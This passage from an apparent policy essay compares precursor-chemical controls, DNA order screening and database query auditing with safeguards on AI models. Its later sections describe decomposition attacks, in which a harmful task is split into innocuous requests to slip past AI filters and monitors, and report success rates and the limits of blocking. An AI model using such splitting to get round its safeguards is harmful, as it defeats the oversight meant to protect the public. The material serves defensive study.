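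Thirty of those were new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in February 2026. Victims and relatives accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting her. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that on 7 December the company asked federal courts to dismiss the suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn police, unlike a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. It added that ChatGPT had refused her prompts more than 1,800 times. OpenAI can cite those refusals as evidence that its safeguards worked, but they may also help the plaintiffs, because the company can hardly say it had no warning about her after refusing her so often. The judge had already refused to keep all of her conversations sealed, so the public should be able to see much of what ChatGPT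 did answer.

OpenAI makes a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned. Plaintiffs can answer that a company is more than a bystander when its own model wrote the replies.

Courts have so far ruled mainly on whether such suits may go ahead. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a suit over a teenager's suicide against Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. That leaves the mushroom ruling intact for ideas, but doesn't settle whether giving a dangerous answer is a design defect or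 an idea that somebody misused. In 2026 another federal judge let a suit continue over a man who killed his mother and then himself, but the dispute was about parallel proceedings in state court, according to Courthouse News.

State governments are trying other legal approaches. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, mainly for describing its products as safer than they were (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). This claim concerns what the company told the public, so it may avoid some of the difficulty of blaming a supplier for a customer's crime. Florida's attorney general, who had sued in June, also wants a new law imposing heavy fines on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*).

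### What a supplier must refuse and what it may refuse

A supplier must refuse when going ahead would be a crime. In America, such crimes include teaching bomb-making to someone the teacher knows is planning violence, and probably selling anything useful to a customer known to be planning a murder. In England, they include giving most help that the supplier believes will assist a crime, unless giving it is reasonable. Some trades have further duties, such as using order forms for morphine or, for some chemical sellers, making checks. Negligence law is less definite, so a company may learn only after a trial that it should have refused.

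A court can also require a refusal in a single case. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which makes a person liable for giving something to someone he should know is dangerous with it. OpenAI had suspended the man's account the day before she sued, and the judge said it would stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

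A supplier may refuse much more than the law requires. Lauria could have dropped the nine or ten prostitutes among his customers on mere suspicion, and the Utica grocers could have stopped selling to anyone who made them nervous. But a business can't break its contracts or, under laws such as California's Unruh Act, turn customers away because of their race or religion, and public utilities generally have to serve everyone. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* includes the argument that users have a right to receive a chatbot's output. Free-speech law mostly restricts governments, so that argument is stronger against a law that compels refusals than against a company that chooses to refuse.

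Telephone companies in Lauria's state had a stricter duty than he did. In a 1964 case before the California Public Utilities Commission, a company explained that it had to disconnect a customer because it had reasonable cause to believe she was using, or would use, the line to break the law. Two years later the state's supreme court held in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* that police must show a magistrate probable cause before a line is disconnected, and that the customer must get a prompt chance to object. A private company that refuses a customer on its own initiative usually doesn't have to offer either protection.

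## What happened when governments controlled precursor chemicals

A government that restricts a poison affects everyone who buys it, unlike a telephone company that disconnects one suspect, which needs evidence about only that customer. In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that if people bought poisons only to commit murder, the state could rightly forbid anyone to make or sell them. But he noted that people also need poisons for innocent and useful purposes, and any restriction on murderers applies to these buyers too.

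Mill distrusted preventive laws because almost any freedom makes some offence easier, and a government could use that to justify restricting nearly anything. He thought officials and private people could step in when somebody was plainly preparing a crime, but someone buying poison usually shows no sign of planning one.

Mill proposed that the seller record the date, the buyer's name and address, the substance and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer had no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill opposed requiring a prescription for every sale because that would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses. Keeping a record takes an honest buyer only a few minutes, but it makes a poisoner leave evidence that could get him hanged. Britain had already required similar records for arsenic since 1851, and American druggists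 could buy printed registers. Chicago Medical Book Co.'s *"Universal" Poison Register*, which had a space for each purchaser's name, was in its fourth edition by 1887.

Such a record deters only people who expect an investigation afterwards. It suited Victorian poisonings, where the police had a body and a few suspects in one household. It is much less useful against a buyer who gives a false name or doesn't expect to survive his attack, or when thousands of people buy the same product every day and nobody checks the entries.

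### From recording to banning

Modern laws add stronger controls to the sales record Mill proposed. They can make sellers report suspicious orders, require a licence before a sale, or ban the sale altogether. Each burdens honest buyers more than the one before, though reporting may not burden most of them at all if sellers report only a few orders.

Article 12 of the 1988 UN convention against drug trafficking relies mainly on recording and reporting. Governments must monitor trade in listed chemicals, make traders document their shipments and keep the documents for at least two years, and have suspicious orders reported to the authorities. If an importing country asks, the exporting country must warn it before certain chemicals leave. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which oversees the treaty, runs an online system for these warnings. According to INCB's *Precursors 2024*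 (2025), 145 countries use it regularly. But only 81 of the 191 member states sent the board their annual reports by the 2024 deadline.

American law requires a record like Mill's for sales of cold medicines that contain pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that illegal laboratories also used to make methamphetamine. Under a federal law that took effect in 2006, shops must keep these medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check each buyer's identification and write down the sale. A customer may buy no more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day or 9 grams in 30 days. A pharmacist can't apply the monthly limit without knowing what the customer bought in other shops, so many states have linked pharmacies' logs electronically to form a stateful monitor.

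The European Union uses all four kinds of control for chemicals that people can turn into explosives. Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides them into two lists, restricted and reportable. Members of the public may not buy or possess restricted precursors above a set concentration, though a member state may license individuals to buy some of them at somewhat higher concentrations. Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant has a legitimate use, whether a safer product would do, and the applicant's background. A licence is rather like trusted access to an AI model. Anyone may buy reportable precursors. Sellers may refuse a suspicious transaction involving chemicals on either list, and must report it to the authorities within 24 hours. For restricted precursors, they must also check that a business customer really is a business and keep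 the record for 18 months.

A 2013 EU regulation let member states register buyers of restricted precursors instead of licensing them. The 2019 regulation removed that option, so European legislators decided that the record of buyers Mill proposed was not enough for these chemicals. A bomber may not care whether the police identify him afterwards. Bombings are rare, so it is very hard to measure whether the stricter rule has prevented any.

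A government can also reserve the stronger control for the places where it expects misuse. Xinhua's *China expands export control on precursor chemicals to U.S., Mexico, Canada* (2026) reports that since 22 September, Chinese exporters have needed permits to send any of 18 listed chemicals to the United States, Mexico or Canada. They need permits for 41 chemicals going to Myanmar, Laos or Afghanistan. They can send these chemicals to any other country without a permit. This spares firms that trade with the rest of the world from applying for permits, but the control works only if other countries stop the chemicals from being sent on to the six restricted ones.

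### The 1995 shutdown

The best evidence that such controls can reduce harm comes from the United States in 1995. That May, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that may have supplied more than half of the ephedrine and pseudoephedrine used to make methamphetamine nationally. According to a U.S. Department of Justice account of the wider operation, agents seized over 25 metric tons of the two chemicals from three "rogue" companies between May and December. Legitimate chemical companies also cooperated voluntarily, which kept another 11 shipments, totalling 15.5 metric tons, from reaching the rogue companies.

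Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, treated the shutdown as a natural experiment because it was so sudden and large that another cause is unlikely to explain what followed. Their before-and-after comparison used the prices and purity of drugs that agents had obtained, and records of hospital admissions, drug treatment, arrests and drug tests on people under arrest.

The price of methamphetamine tripled, and its purity fell from 90 per cent to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines dropped by 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent, and felony arrests for methamphetamine by 50 per cent.

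The market then recovered. The price was back to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions, treatment admissions and arrests had nearly returned to theirs within 18 months. *Methamphetamine precursor chemical control*, an account of the DEA's work in this period, describes how traffickers began to use substitute chemicals and to divert shipments from other distributors at home and abroad, which partly explains the recovery.

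Eighteen months of fewer admissions is still a benefit, and the government achieved it without restricting pharmacy customers. Critics who call the operation a failure because it didn't last are judging it too harshly. But Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime, although many police forces believed that methamphetamine caused both. Perhaps the drug causes less crime than they thought, or perhaps the people who gave it up for a few months were not the ones committing burglaries. Either way, a government that had justified the shutdown by promising fewer burglaries would have been wrong, even though the operation cut drug use sharply.

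Other governments may find even this temporary success hard to repeat. Dobkin and Nicosia, quoted in *It's hard to change a market*, attribute the success to a highly concentrated supply of precursors. When two companies sell most of a chemical, shutting them down leaves buyers with few alternatives, at least for a while. If 200 companies had each sold a little, closing two would probably have had little noticeable effect.

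Time-series studies by James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu support the same conclusion. In such studies, researchers use the pattern before a rule took effect to estimate what would have happened without it, then compare that estimate with what did happen. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* (Petruželka and Barták, 2020) summarises the findings. Methamphetamine arrests fell after American rules aimed at chemicals that large producers used, though they later rebounded, while rules aimed at small producers had no effect on arrests. Hospital admissions fell too. Researchers using this method can mistake the effect of another change at the same date for an effect of the rule. That is less likely here because the results differed between large and small producers, and a general fall in drug use should have shown up after both kinds of rule.

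Chemical controls may have had a similar effect on cocaine. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* reports that American controls in 1989 and 2006 temporarily affected its availability, but that it is unclear why these measures worked when others did not.

### Limits on cold medicine

The limits on cold medicine burdened far more people than the 1995 shutdown did, and achieved less. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, studied 35 states that restricted sales between 2004 and 2006, before the federal law covered everyone. The states acted in different months, so each month the researchers could compare states that had restricted sales with those that had not yet. If a state with new limits had 40 fewer laboratories than before, while states without them had 10 fewer, the researchers would attribute a drop of 30 to the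 limits. They also adjusted for each state's own trend.

The limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by an estimated 36 per cent. Small laboratories declined most, so production in the United States fell less, by about 25 per cent. Yet the drug's price, adjusted for quality, did not rise. The share of workers and hospital patients testing positive did not change significantly, and neither did drug arrests. This is most likely because users switched to methamphetamine from outside their state, especially from Mexico, since the DEA saw imports increase at about that time.

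Amphetamine-related hospital cases did fall nationally just after the limits arrived. According to *Evaluation of Amphetamine-Related Hospitalizations and Associated Clinical Outcomes and Costs*, American hospitals treated 83,873 cases in 2005 and 55,447 in 2008, a fall of 34 per cent. But if the limits had caused this, states that adopted them early should have improved early, and Dobkin and colleagues found no sign that they did. Mexico was restricting pseudoephedrine in the same years, which may be a better explanation. The comparison between states could still miss part of the effect, because closing laboratories in one state may also reduce supply in neighbouring states without limits. By 2015, cases had risen to 206,180.

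Home laboratories leave toxic waste and can injure neighbours who have nothing to do with drugs, so Dobkin and colleagues count the reduction in laboratories as a policy success even though drug use did not change. Whether the limits succeeded depends on which harm legislators meant to prevent. Some of the 36 per cent reduction may reflect where the police were looking, because the researchers could count only laboratories that had been found.

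Oregon in 2006 and Mississippi in 2010 went further and adopted the rule Mill had rejected, making pseudoephedrine available only on prescription. The economist Scott Cunningham, with Finlay and Stoecker, compared Mississippi with a synthetic counterfactual, a weighted mixture of other states chosen to closely match Mississippi's earlier figures. They concluded that such a law can reduce the number of small laboratories, but found no evidence that it affected the price of methamphetamine. Users therefore probably lost little, and the researchers thought production might move out of the state. Both states dropped the prescription requirement in January 2022.

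Results from other countries are no more encouraging. Petruželka and Barták report an Australian study in which production fell, supply offences rose and possession did not change after electronic tracking of pharmacy sales began. In Canada, methamphetamine-related hospital admissions increased after some precursor rules and had no relation to others. The Canadian researchers attributed the increase to criminal organisations replacing small producers.

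Petruželka and Barták studied the Czech Republic, which tightened its rules on cold medicine step by step from 2009. Because the change was gradual, they used a statistical test to find the dates when monthly arrests and hospital cases shifted, instead of choosing a date themselves. They associate the rules with more involvement of organised and foreign groups, but not with fewer arrests or non-fatal intoxications. Before the rules, people usually got the medicine from local pharmacies and made methamphetamine in kitchens. Afterwards they got the medicine mainly from neighbouring countries, and larger laboratories appeared. Of the 300 methamphetamine laboratories reported in the EU in 2017, 264 were still in the Czech Republic.

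The Czech evidence shows that the rules did not suppress the market, but it is weaker on organised crime. Several of the shifts happened around 2013, when the police made drug markets a priority. Arrests of organised groups would probably have risen then even if the groups had not grown. The researchers analysed heroin separately as a check, but heroin cases had begun falling in 2010 for reasons that may be unrelated to either policy.

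### New chemicals for old ones

Methamphetamine producers were adapting to precursor laws long before the limits on cold medicine. In 1988 Congress regulated ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in bulk powder but not in processed forms such as tablets. It extended the rules to ephedrine tablets in 1993 and tightened those on pseudoephedrine products in 1996 and 2000, but exempted blister packs. According to Dobkin and colleagues, producers responded to each law by switching to whatever it left unregulated, and eventually turned to the cold medicine on pharmacy shelves. Because Congress regulated one form at a time, producers gradually moved to the product with the most lawful users.

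Internationally, producers now switch between chemicals as well. INCB's report for 2024 covers more than 500 incidents that governments shared through its communication system, including seizures and suspicious shipments. They involved 147 chemicals, of which only 18, or about 12 per cent, were under international control. The count gives a chemical found once the same weight as one found by the ton, so it doesn't show how much of the material was uncontrolled. Officials may also be more likely to report a substance they haven't seen before. But the count does show that producers have tried many alternatives. This is partly a sign that controls work, since traffickers would have little reason to use unfamiliar chemicals if the controlled ones were easy to get.

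Some of these alternatives are designer precursors, close relatives of a controlled chemical that manufacturers make specifically to avoid the controls and that usually have no recognised legitimate use. Listing them one at a time is slow. In March 2024 a UN commission voted to control 18 more chemicals, but the decision didn't take effect until that December. Sixteen of the 18 were designer precursors from two closely related series, and the commission listed each series together to block the obvious next substitutes as well. None of the sixteen had any known legitimate use or regular trade, so controlling them burdens honest buyers about as little as the ban on Indian iron did.

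The other two were precursors of fentanyl. In March 2025 governments used INCB's warning system to stop three tons of one of them, which had been under control only since December. UN Information Service's *International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (2026) estimates that the shipment could have produced 1.4 to 3.3 tons of fentanyl. Mishra (2026), in *UN drug alert stops shipment*, gives the equivalent as up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. Neither figure measures lives saved, because the intended buyer may have found another seller or another chemical.

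Regulators keep adding to their lists. The EU began controlling nine more drug precursors on 18 September 2026, after the first assessments by its own drugs agency. Eight of them are used to make one family of synthetic stimulants (EUDA, 2026). Regulators also use milder measures for chemicals that they can't easily ban. INCB has a voluntary version of its warning system for unlisted chemicals and, as of its 2024 report, regularly notified 66 importing governments of such shipments. Xinhua's *China warns against diversion of two chemicals for narcotics production* (2026) reports that China's narcotics office told companies in September 2026 to watch for the diversion of two chemicals, after warning about eight others in May. Chinese police had by then seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors since the start of 2025.

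Warnings rely on sellers' judgement and have little effect on those who want the business. *The Storefront Loophole* (Latham, 2026) reported in November that three American-registered online marketplaces were carrying advertisements from five Chinese chemical companies that the US government had already targeted with measures such as sanctions and indictments. The government had also seized the websites of companies in this trade. A seller that loses its own website can still advertise on someone else's, so controlling the chemical also means controlling the places where people sell it.

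### What honest buyers paid

The studies of American cold medicine measure laboratories, arrests and hospital cases much more carefully than the burden on people with colds. Dobkin and colleagues say the limits burdened manufacturers, retailers and legitimate consumers, but don't estimate by how much. The direct effect on most customers was a short wait at the counter and an entry in a log. The limits were harder on people without identification and on parents who reached the monthly limit because several children were ill.

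The controls also did a larger, less visible harm by leading many manufacturers to replace pseudoephedrine with another decongestant, phenylephrine, so that their products could stay on open shelves. In September 2023 advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration concluded unanimously that phenylephrine taken by mouth at the usual dose doesn't relieve congestion, and in November 2024 the agency proposed to withdraw its approval for that use. So for nearly twenty years, many customers who avoided the pharmacy counter had been buying a decongestant that didn't work. A count of refused sales would not include them, because nobody had refused them anything. An AI company that counts false blocks could similarly miss users who expect a refusal and settle for worse help elsewhere.

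Under a prescription rule, a patient may have to pay for an appointment to treat a cold that will be gone in a week. Mississippi's rule reduced the number of small laboratories, but there was no sign that people used less methamphetamine. Identity checks are easier to defend, since they burden each buyer much less and probably prevented many fires and poisonings. But their defenders should claim only that the checks reduced the number of laboratories, which the evidence supports, and not that they reduced drug use.

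Controls also cost legitimate sellers money, because they have to keep records, train staff to notice strange orders and sometimes turn away a good customer. Large companies can spread that expense over many sales, but a small one may stop stocking the product. INCB concedes that traders sell these chemicals openly around the world and that only a small portion goes to illegal laboratories, which makes controls hard to design. The 1995 shutdown avoided most of the costs to legitimate sellers because the government acted against a few companies on evidence about their own conduct. Governments can do this only when such companies exist and investigators can find them.

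### DNA ordered in parts

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Nearly all of these orders are for ordinary research, but someone could split an order for a dangerous organism's material into parts that would not be dangerous alone. Companies that screen their orders therefore compare the sequence against databases of dangerous organisms. They also check who the buyer is, whether the institution exists and whether it has a plausible reason for the order.

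In the United States, a framework published by the White House science office in 2024 has been the main rule. It made buying only from gene synthesis providers that screen orders, verify customers, keep records and report suspicious requests a condition of federal research funding. It placed no duty on companies that sold only to private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version, leaving providers unsure what they had to do. The UK government published voluntary guidance in October 2024 that recommends similar checks and records. Many large providers already belonged to an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen orders and keep records for at least eight years.

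A 2023 test suggested that these checks were weak against orders split into parts. With the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of a dangerous virus from 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. Shipping the pieces was legal. The result probably overstates the danger somewhat, because a provider that looked into these customers would have found real biosecurity researchers, and a stranger with no institution might have had more trouble. But most providers evidently did not treat the pieces themselves as a reason to refuse the order.

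Good records let a provider compare a new order with the same customer's earlier ones. But like the banks that sold Ratzlaf checks, the provider can't see what the customer bought elsewhere. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a way to share data among providers about customers who might be fraudulent or malicious. This is harder than linking pharmacy logs, which mostly show who bought cold medicine. A DNA order can reveal what a drug company is working on years before it files a patent, and customers expect providers to keep it secret. Providers could protect most trade secrets by sharing only the names of customers they had refused. But if one company refused a scientist by mistake, the others might then refuse her too.

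## Mathematical limits on stopping requests that are harmless one by one

DNA companies could catch more split orders if they shared their records, but even complete records don't always help. For example, the owner of a statistical database can see every question asked of it, but the answers to harmless questions can still reveal confidential data when combined.

Suppose a company with 40 employees lets its staff ask for salary totals, but only for groups of ten or more, so that nobody can look up a colleague. An employee asks for the total for all 40 people, which is $2,400,000, and then for the total for everyone outside the legal department, which is $2,312,000. The company has one lawyer, whose salary is therefore

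$$2{,}400{,}000 - 2{,}312{,}000 = 88{,}000$$

The rule allowed both questions, and both answers were correct. Raising the minimum would hardly help, because groups of 40 and 39 would meet almost any minimum the company could set.

The company could instead use query auditing, in which a stateful monitor compares each new question with the earlier ones and refuses it if the answers together would reveal somebody's salary. The monitor would give the first total and refuse the second, even to an accountant who needed the second for a budget. It would also have to treat the whole staff as one person, because two employees could ask one question each and compare answers.

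### Refusals that reveal the answer

An auditor can also leak a secret by refusing. Shmatikov's university slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim, adapted here to salaries. A user learns that three people earn $150,000 in total, then asks for the highest salary. The auditor checks the real salaries and refuses only if the answer would reveal someone's salary. If the highest is $60,000, the answer is safe, because the user can't tell who earns it. If it is $50,000, all three people must earn that amount, or the total would be lower. The auditor therefore refuses only when the salaries are equal, so a user who knows how it works can deduce all three from the refusal.

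Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a way to prevent this. The auditor must decide whether to refuse using only the new question and the earlier questions and answers, not the secret data. Anyone with the same record could predict the decision (hence "simulatable"), so the user learns nothing new from a refusal. But the auditor then has to refuse more often. In the example, it must always refuse to give the highest salary after giving a total of $150,000, because the three salaries could be equal. Most of these refusals withhold an answer that would have been safe.

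The same reasoning applies outside databases. Suppose a manager is asked about each of her staff in turn whether that person will lose their job. If she says "no" for most of them but "no comment" for one, she has revealed that he will lose his. An AI model that refuses only when the true answer is dangerous reveals information in a similar way, which is a reason to refuse by topic, before working out the answer.

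Database owners can also add a small random error to each total instead of refusing requests, so that subtracting one total from another yields mostly error. Differential privacy, the mathematical form of this idea, limits how much any one person's record can affect the published results. NIST, the US standards agency, says that the Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it successfully. The method suits statistics because economists can work with slightly wrong totals, but slightly wrong code is much less useful, and a slightly wrong dose could kill a patient.

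### Limiting what all the answers reveal

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, apply the privacy researchers' approach to language models. Their opening example is much like the bank fraud, since it involves somebody who wants to cheat old people and asks only innocent-sounding questions. They measure how much a wrongdoer learns from all the answers together, whether or not any single answer looks harmful. If the wrongdoer gives the correct answer to a harmful question a probability of $p_0$ beforehand and $p_1$ afterwards, the leakage is

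$$L = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

Multiplying by $p_1$ keeps the measure from exaggerating small gains. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the wrongdoer nearly certain, and the formula gives about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but it leaves him almost as ignorant as before, and the formula gives about 0.02.

The experiments used 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that safety filters had flagged as dangerous. Small models did better on such questions after asking a larger, filtered model innocuous ones. Experts had not considered the original questions explicitly dangerous, so the result shows that information gets past filters but is weak evidence about whether anyone could build a weapon with it.

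A provider could try to guarantee that no answer leaks more than a small amount $\varepsilon$ on average, even to the cleverest questioner. Glukhov and colleagues prove that, in the simplest case, $k$ answers then leak at most $k\varepsilon$ in total. If each answer may leak 0.05, twenty answers may leak 1. To limit that total to 0.1, the provider must limit each answer to 0.005. When the answers depend on one another in more complicated ways, the bound has an extra term. The bound also assumes that the safeguard can't use the history of earlier requests, as happens when a wrongdoer keeps starting new conversations. If he can ask unlimited questions, the guarantee no longer limits the total leak.

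The limit on leakage also restricts what honest users can learn. Let $U$ be the information that an honest user gains about her own question. Then

$$U \le \varepsilon + \inf\,(H + W)$$

Here $H$ measures how uncertain someone who knew the answer to a harmful question would still be about the answer to hers, and $W$ measures how much the reply steers a wrongdoer towards harmless conclusions. The "inf" means that the bound uses the harmful question and the wrongdoer that make $H + W$ smallest. If she wants a recipe, no answer to a harmful question would settle hers, so $H$ is large and the limit hardly affects her. If she is a vaccine researcher whose question has the same answer as a weapon maker's, $H$ is zero, and she can learn no more than $\varepsilon$ unless the reply also misleads the weapon maker.

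The paper also analyses a simple safeguard that meets the limit by withholding answers at random. Suppose a complete answer could leak up to 1 unit and the provider wants to limit leakage to 0.1. The safeguard answers one request in ten and returns something useless for the rest, so honest users get a tenth of the value they otherwise would. Few providers would want to do this, though they could confine it to sensitive topics.

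To apply these bounds, a provider would need a list of harmful questions and a good idea of what wrongdoers already believe, and nobody has either in full. The theorems therefore show that honest users with closely related questions must lose something, but not how many such users a real service has.

### The price of blocking requests that a service can't link

Sun and colleagues measure the loss by the number of requests blocked, which providers can count. Requests for the bank-style template, the mailing script and the list of retirement homes may come from three innocent users or from one fraudster who will combine the answers on his own computer. If the service's records are the same in both cases, any safeguard must treat both cases the same way. The paper proves that studying those records more closely doesn't help, even if the provider also examines draft answers or the model's internal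 activity, because the provider still can't tell who will receive the answers.

The paper describes the best possible safeguard as one with the complete history, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of what each request would supply. Suppose, contrary to fact, that the fraudster needs all three answers and can't get them anywhere else. On the same day, 50 innocent people ask for the template, 400 for the script and 30 for the list. The safeguard can't tell the fraudster's request for the list from the 30 innocent ones, so to have a 50 per cent chance of blocking the fraudster, it must block each innocent request with the same probability. On average, it would block 15 innocent requests for the list, or 200 for the script if it used that instead.

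With several harmful tasks, the calculation uses the least-requested necessary piece of each. Let $c_{hi}$ be the number of matched benign requests for piece $i$ of task $h$, and let

$$D = \sum_h \min_i c_{hi}$$

If $B$ is the expected number of matched benign requests that the safeguard blocks, the lowest success rate it can guarantee across all the tasks is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

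No safeguard can do better, because disrupting a task with probability $r$ requires blocking, on average, at least $r$ times the number of innocent requests for the piece of the task that has the fewest. A simple policy does equally well. The provider makes one secret random choice. With probability $B/D$ it blocks every request for that piece of every task, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

Sun and colleagues work through a case with 91 harmful programming tasks made up of 365 pieces, with one matched benign request for each piece. Stopping all 91 tasks means blocking one piece of each, so $D$ is 91 and the share of matched benign requests blocked is

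$$\frac{91}{365} \approx 24.9\%$$

A provider that accepts false blocks on only 1 per cent of these requests can block 3.65 of them on average. The success rate is then at least $1 - 3.65/91$, or about 96 per cent.

With the 11,393 matched benign requests in the paper's full dataset, $D$ is 1,998, and complete protection blocks 17.5 per cent of them. The percentage is lower because demand for the pieces varies, and blocking the piece of each task with the least benign demand affects fewer innocent users than blocking an average piece. Capping blocked benign requests at 1 per cent still leaves attackers with a success rate of about 94 per cent.

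Neither percentage is an estimate for a real service. The researchers began with 500 synthetic tasks and kept only those with at least ten matched benign requests for every piece. Language models wrote those requests, so their numbers don't reflect how many people want each piece. A real harmful task might include a piece that almost nobody else needs, so that stopping the task would block far fewer benign requests, or it might depend entirely on pieces that thousands of people request every day.

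The theorem makes other assumptions that can understate or overstate the safeguard's effectiveness. It treats every piece as part of only one task. If tasks share pieces, one block can disrupt several tasks, and the loss from complete protection falls from 17.5 to 13.4 per cent when four-fifths of the pieces are shared. The theorem also assumes that a wrongdoer has no substitute for a blocked piece. If the wrongdoer can find one, as methamphetamine producers usually did, the safeguard is less effective than the formula implies. Conversely, the formula counts a task as successful once someone has all the pieces, although assembling them may fail. When the researchers tried 491 tasks with no defence in place, they obtained a complete working result in only 262.

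The theorem assumes only one try at each piece. Repeated tries worsen the trade-off. In an easier test of whether any defence could succeed, two policies worked against a single try but lost nearly all their protection when one retry was allowed.

The paper also tests ten policies, including one with no defence and one given exact information about what each request would supply. Each policy was allowed to block at most 1 per cent of matched benign requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones, and none gave useful protection within those limits. In the main test, the best policy that stayed within both limits and blocked anything relevant judged each request together with a summary of earlier ones, but 97.6 per cent of harmful tasks still succeeded. On a separate set of unfamiliar tasks, the same policy cut the success rate to 2.5 per cent, but only by blocking 64.7 per cent of matched benign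 requests. Its false-block rate was only 3.3 per cent across all benign requests in that test, most of which were unrelated to the harmful tasks.

### Choosing the piece with the fewest innocent users

A wrongdoer who needs every piece fails if he is missing one. In the invented version of the fraud, refusing all three requests would block 480 innocent people, while refusing only the list would block 30 and stop the fraudster just as well. The provider should therefore refuse the necessary piece with the fewest innocent users and answer the other requests. This is a strong argument against refusing everything that might contribute to a harm.

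Blocking works best when a harmful project needs a piece that no innocent person wants, because the provider can refuse it without blocking any matched benign requests. Rav Zevid's ban on Indian iron came close to this, as did the UN controls on designer precursors that had no legitimate use.

In reality the list is public, so refusing it would inconvenience 30 people without stopping any wrongdoer. A provider must first establish that a wrongdoer can't easily get the piece elsewhere or do without it. That takes detailed knowledge of each harmful task, and the theorem covers only tasks the provider has already listed.

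A count of users also treats every false block as equally bad. Blocking thirty people who are looking for care for a parent may do more harm than blocking fifty who want a template for a notice, so a provider might reasonably block the template instead. Counting the tasks stopped has the same problem, because it ignores how dangerous each task is. In the full dataset, a provider could disrupt a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23 per cent of matched benign requests, but those are the tasks that can be stopped with the fewest false blocks. The most dangerous tasks may require more false blocks and still deserve priority.

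### Knowing who is asking

All these results depend on the provider being unable to tell the wrongdoer's request from the others. Suppose the innocent users of each piece always come from one stable group that the service recognises, while the wrongdoer uses a new account. The provider can then choose one necessary piece for each task, block the first request for it from any unfamiliar group and let familiar groups through. In the full dataset, this stops every task if nobody can retry, and blocks one innocent request for each of the 91 tasks, or about 0.8 per cent of the 11,393.

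Real users are unlikely to be so easy to recognise. Sun and colleagues also simulated intermediate cases, where benign requests came from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar groups. When no more than 1 per cent of matched benign requests could be wrongly blocked, the median success rate for harmful tasks was about 80 per cent. Partial recognition helped, but not nearly enough. It also burdens newcomers most, since a student making her first request looks more like the wrongdoer than a company that has used the service for years does.

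In a comparison of three safeguards with perfect information about what each request supplies, the results depended heavily on how well each could identify who received the answers. The first keeps a separate record for each account or group of accounts that the service can link. It blocks no benign requests, but it stops no harmful tasks when a wrongdoer spreads his requests over new accounts. The second keeps a single record for all users. It stops every harmful task but also blocks 22.3 per cent of matched benign requests, because it adds together answers that went to unrelated people. The third can identify who will receive each answer, and it stops every harmful task without blocking any benign requests. No real service has that information, though a monitor that sees a whole conversation comes closer to it when one user asks for all the pieces there.

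Providers can try to get closer by verifying identities, requiring payment or limiting how many requests a new user may make. The linked pharmacy logs for cold medicine also depend on identity checks. Such measures have drawbacks, since some honest users lack suitable documents and others don't want a company to connect their names to their questions.

Even perfect identification wouldn't show that several people are working together. The drug traffickers who sent different people from bank to bank could have given each of them genuine papers. Authorisation deals with this better, because the provider gives a sensitive piece of information only to people with an approved use for it, much as EU governments license buyers of restricted chemicals. The provider then doesn't have to work out whether strangers will combine their answers. However, it must trust the people it approves, and it refuses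 everyone else, including legitimate users with no institution to vouch for them.

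## Experiments on detecting harmful tasks split into harmless requests

When one user asks for the bank-style template, the mailing script and the list of retirement homes in a single conversation, a stateful monitor can read the three requests together. The limits that Sun and colleagues proved don't apply, because they concern requests that a service can't link. Researchers have tested how often monitors recognise a split task in this setting, but have measured false blocks much less consistently.

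### A judgement after every step

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues assembled 4,634 tasks, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. The tasks include questions, requests for images, and jobs for agents, which are models that use tools such as email. Without a monitor, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average.

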